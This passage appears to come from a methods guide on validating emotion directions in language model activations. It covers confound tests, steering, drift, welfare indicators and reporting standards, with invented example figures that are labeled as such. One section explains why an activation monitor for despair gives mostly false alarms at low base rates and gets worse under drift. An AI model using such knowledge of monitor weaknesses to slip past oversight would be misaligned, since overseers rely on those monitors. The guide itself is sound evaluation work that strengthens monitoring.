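This step can draw on the four kinds of validity that Li and colleagues used. The team testing the axis writes passages in which joy and a competing concept vary independently. For example, a passage about quiet contentment and one about a noisy celebration might have the same joy rating. The axis passes if changing the competing concept changes the axis reading by less than the limit from step 1.

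A difference that isn't statistically significant is not enough to pass, because a small test can miss a large effect. In *Do Knowledge and Reasoning Oriented Benchmarks Induce Stable Representation Signatures in LLMs?* (2026), researchers checked one of their tests with artificial shifts and could not establish that it would reliably detect even the largest, so they did not treat a negative result as evidence that no effect existed. For the same reason, the team requires the whole 95% interval to lie within the limit.

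| Change, with joy ratings held constant (invented) | Shift in reading | 95% interval | Within 0.3? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More formal | 0.05 | −0.02 to 0.12 | Yes |
| Livelier | 0.22 | 0.15 to 0.29 | Yes |
| Model succeeding at its task | 0.56 | 0.45 to 0.67 | No |

The last result rules out some uses but not others. When the model only reads a customer review, it has no task to fail. But in the model's own replies during a long coding task, a fall in the reading might mean only that the code isn't working.

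### Step 6: Intervene

This step tests whether the axis affects the model's behavior. The team steers the model along the axis, staying within the range of readings found in ordinary text, then removes the axis and compares the effect with that of random changes of the same size. The team should also measure something other than emotional wording, such as a choice between two options. The axis fails if an effect appears only at extreme strengths or if random changes have similar effects.

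Even if an emotion axis passes an intervention test, the intervention may have worked through a pathway that is normally inactive, as *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) warns.

In the invented case, a judge picks the reply steered toward joy as the happier one in 86% of pairs, compared with 54% for random directions. Removing the axis lowers the model's accuracy at classifying messages by 0.7 percentage points, while matched random changes lower it by 0.5. The axis can change the tone of a reply, but the team has no good evidence that the model depends on it.

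### Step 7: Retest in long conversations and after updates

To test for drift, the team repeats a fixed set of passages after many different conversations. The axis passes if the passages stay in the same order along it and their average readings move by no more than the limit from step 1. The team also needs to repeat the causal test, because Lampinen and colleagues found that steering along a direction can have very different effects at different points in a conversation.

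Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, validated directions for sad versus happy, bored versus interested, distracted versus focused, and planning versus impulsive within ten-turn conversations. They tested eight Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, while another model played the user. To compute each direction, they took the difference between activations from replies under two opposing system prompts, then divided each entry of that difference by the entry's variance. Without that division, the separation in Gemma models collapsed or reversed across ranges of layers because a single entry had a very large variance.

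The causal test compared two replies to the same message, steered in opposite directions. An outside model judged which reply sounded, for example, happier or more interested. Its accuracy was 63 to 97% across the 32 combinations of model and concept, with a median of 82%.

They also added an instruction to the conversations, such as to respond in the happiest way possible, and regenerated replies. They then deleted the instruction and took the reading on the new reply. The readings differed in the expected direction in all 32 combinations, and the difference was significant in 31. The count was the same without the first turn, although the differences after that turn were smaller for interest and impulsivity.

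These tests show that the directions track the emotion a reply expresses. But a very happy reply also contains happy words, so a sentiment classifier might have passed the tests too. Ten short turns are a weak test of drift.

After 30 turns, the gap between joyful and sad passages on the invented axis is still 1.9 units, but every reading has moved 0.5 units toward sadness. That shift exceeds the limit of 0.3, so the axis fails for any use that relies on a fixed zero in long conversations.

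An emotion axis needs new validation after each model update. In one pair of Gemma models, further training left the emotion geometry almost unchanged, but the same vectors gave unrelated readings before and after. *Machine Psychometrics* (Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin, 2026) proposes profiles of AI systems that apply only to a particular version and domain, with continued monitoring for drift, and an emotion axis needs the same restriction.

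### Which tests each use needs

| Use | Steps | Additional requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory picture | 1, 2 and the random directions in 4 | A caption that calls it exploratory |
| Emotional content of text | 1 to 5 | New tests after each model update |
| Monitor | 1 to 5 and 7 | Error rates on real text, with true cases as rare as they really are |
| Explanation of behavior | 1 to 7 | Evidence that removing the axis changes that behavior |
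| Welfare indicator | 1 to 7 | Evidence that the reading concerns the assistant, and an argument linking it to welfare |

An exploratory plot only has to suggest ideas to test later. A measure of emotional content needs more validation, but it describes the text, so it doesn't matter whether the model uses the axis. A monitor can also rely on a correlation, as long as the correlation holds in the conversations where the monitor runs.

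An explanation needs the causal tests because it implies the behavior would have been different without the emotion representation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* suggests another check, in which two groups of people predict the model's behavior on new inputs, but only one group sees the explanation. If the explanation doesn't improve the predictions, it has little practical value.

An emotion axis is hardest to validate as an indicator of a model's welfare. A high reading on a sadness axis may reflect the sadness of a character or the user, and the axis can pass every test of how the model represents sadness without showing that this representation matters for the model's welfare.

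The team can use the invented axis to measure the emotional content of reviews. With 2,000 independent reviews for each of two products, the standard error of the difference between their average readings is about 0.03 units. But a difference in liveliness alone could shift an average by 0.22 units, so the team should interpret only differences above 0.3. Removing the axis had no clear effect on the model's behavior, so the team should not use it to explain that behavior.

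### Why a good axis can make a poor monitor

The team also wants to detect despair in single messages. At its chosen threshold, the axis catches 90% of messages that express despair and raises false alarms on 5% of the others. If the readings in both groups follow bell curves with the same spread, this corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.98. But only 1% of messages express despair. Among 10,000 messages, the expected counts are:

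| | Despair | No despair |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 90 | 495 |
| No alarm | 10 | 9,405 |

Only 90 of the 585 alarms, about 15%, are correct. There are 99 negative cases for every true one, so even a 5% error rate on the negatives produces far more false alarms than correct ones.

With the same bell curves, a stricter threshold would raise the share of correct alarms to about half, but it would catch only 68% of true cases. The drift from step 7 moves every reading 0.5 units toward sadness. At the original threshold, this raises the false alarm rate from 5% to about 13%, and only about 7% of alarms are correct.

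The axis therefore fails as a monitor that triggers action by itself. It might still work as a filter that selects messages for a person or a second model to review, if the team can accept missing one in ten true cases. The reviewer must also make different mistakes from the axis, or it will confirm many of the false alarms.

Converting each reading into a calibrated probability of despair would not solve the problem by itself. On 842 questions, Ghosh and colleagues compared models' stated confidence with the agreement among ten sampled answers. Stated confidence had the lower calibration error (0.037 against 0.070), but it was only half as good at separating correct answers from wrong ones because it stayed close to the average success rate. Similarly, if 1% of messages involved despair, a monitor that gave every message a 1% chance would be perfectly calibrated but could not identify which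 messages those were.

### Numeric self-reports are a poor check

One way to try to validate an axis, especially as a welfare indicator, is to ask the model how it feels and compare its answer with the axis reading. Martorell and Bianchi tested this in the same conversations. After each reply, they asked the model to rate its state from 0 to 9, for example how happy it was "right now". They left the question and answer out of the conversation that followed, so earlier ratings couldn't affect later ones. They took axis readings over the reply before the question and again at the token where the answer begins.

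On average, the models' ratings of happiness, interest and focus rose over the ten turns, while the readings for the same states fell. Even in the combinations where ratings and readings had a significant positive association, the reading before the question explained only 2.0% of the variation in ratings, compared with 13.6% for the reading after it.

Asking the model about its feelings moved the reading by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, relative to the start of its next ordinary reply. A question about the length of the last reply moved it just as far, so the shift probably has little to do with being asked about feelings. In Anthropic's welfare readings for Claude Mythos Preview, zero was the average for factual questions, which should remove some of any such shift. A tool with its zero set in ordinary conversation would wrongly record the whole shift as emotion.

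Steering along a direction changed the matching rating as expected in 25 of the 32 combinations, which suggests that the models use these directions when they produce ratings. But the ratings were not specific. A rating was more strongly associated with its own direction than with any of the other three in only 9 combinations, and larger models did no better. The reading after the question may also partly represent the number the model is about to give, as Martorell and Bianchi acknowledge. Agreement between that reading and the rating is therefore weak evidence that either one reflects the model's state during the conversation.

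Disagreement isn't conclusive either, because the axis could be wrong. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) uses a helpful control for a related problem. It altered activations in two models and tested whether the models could report the change, but first checked that a linear probe could detect it. At two later layers, the probe distinguished real from sham interventions without error in both models. If a model fails to report a change that a probe can detect, the failure isn't due to a missing signal.

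### What to report

Some reporting standards proposed for other measures would also help readers judge an emotion axis. Noël recommends giving the score for every prompt wording rather than a summary, reporting how well a direction without the relevant content does under the same procedure, and stating every processing choice. *The Proxy Presumption* (2026) proposes a "Validity Card" for social measures built from text embeddings. At a minimum, the card documents whether the measure is stable and whether it predicts anything beyond topic and style.

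Reports should also claim only what their evidence supports. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) offers a checklist of errors that includes claiming causation from probing alone and claiming generality from a single kind of text. In that work, four language models rated up to 186 claims from interpretability papers and judged that 34 to 51% went beyond what the method supported. The raters agreed only moderately, so the exact share is uncertain, but overclaiming appears to be common.

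*Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that only about half of the papers discussed validity. It recommends publishing a validity checklist as an appendix, with an explanation for every item the researchers skipped. For the invented axis, that appendix would include the shift when the model succeeds at a task and the drift after 30 turns. Neither affects the comparison of product reviews, but both would matter to anyone who reused the axis in a chatbot.
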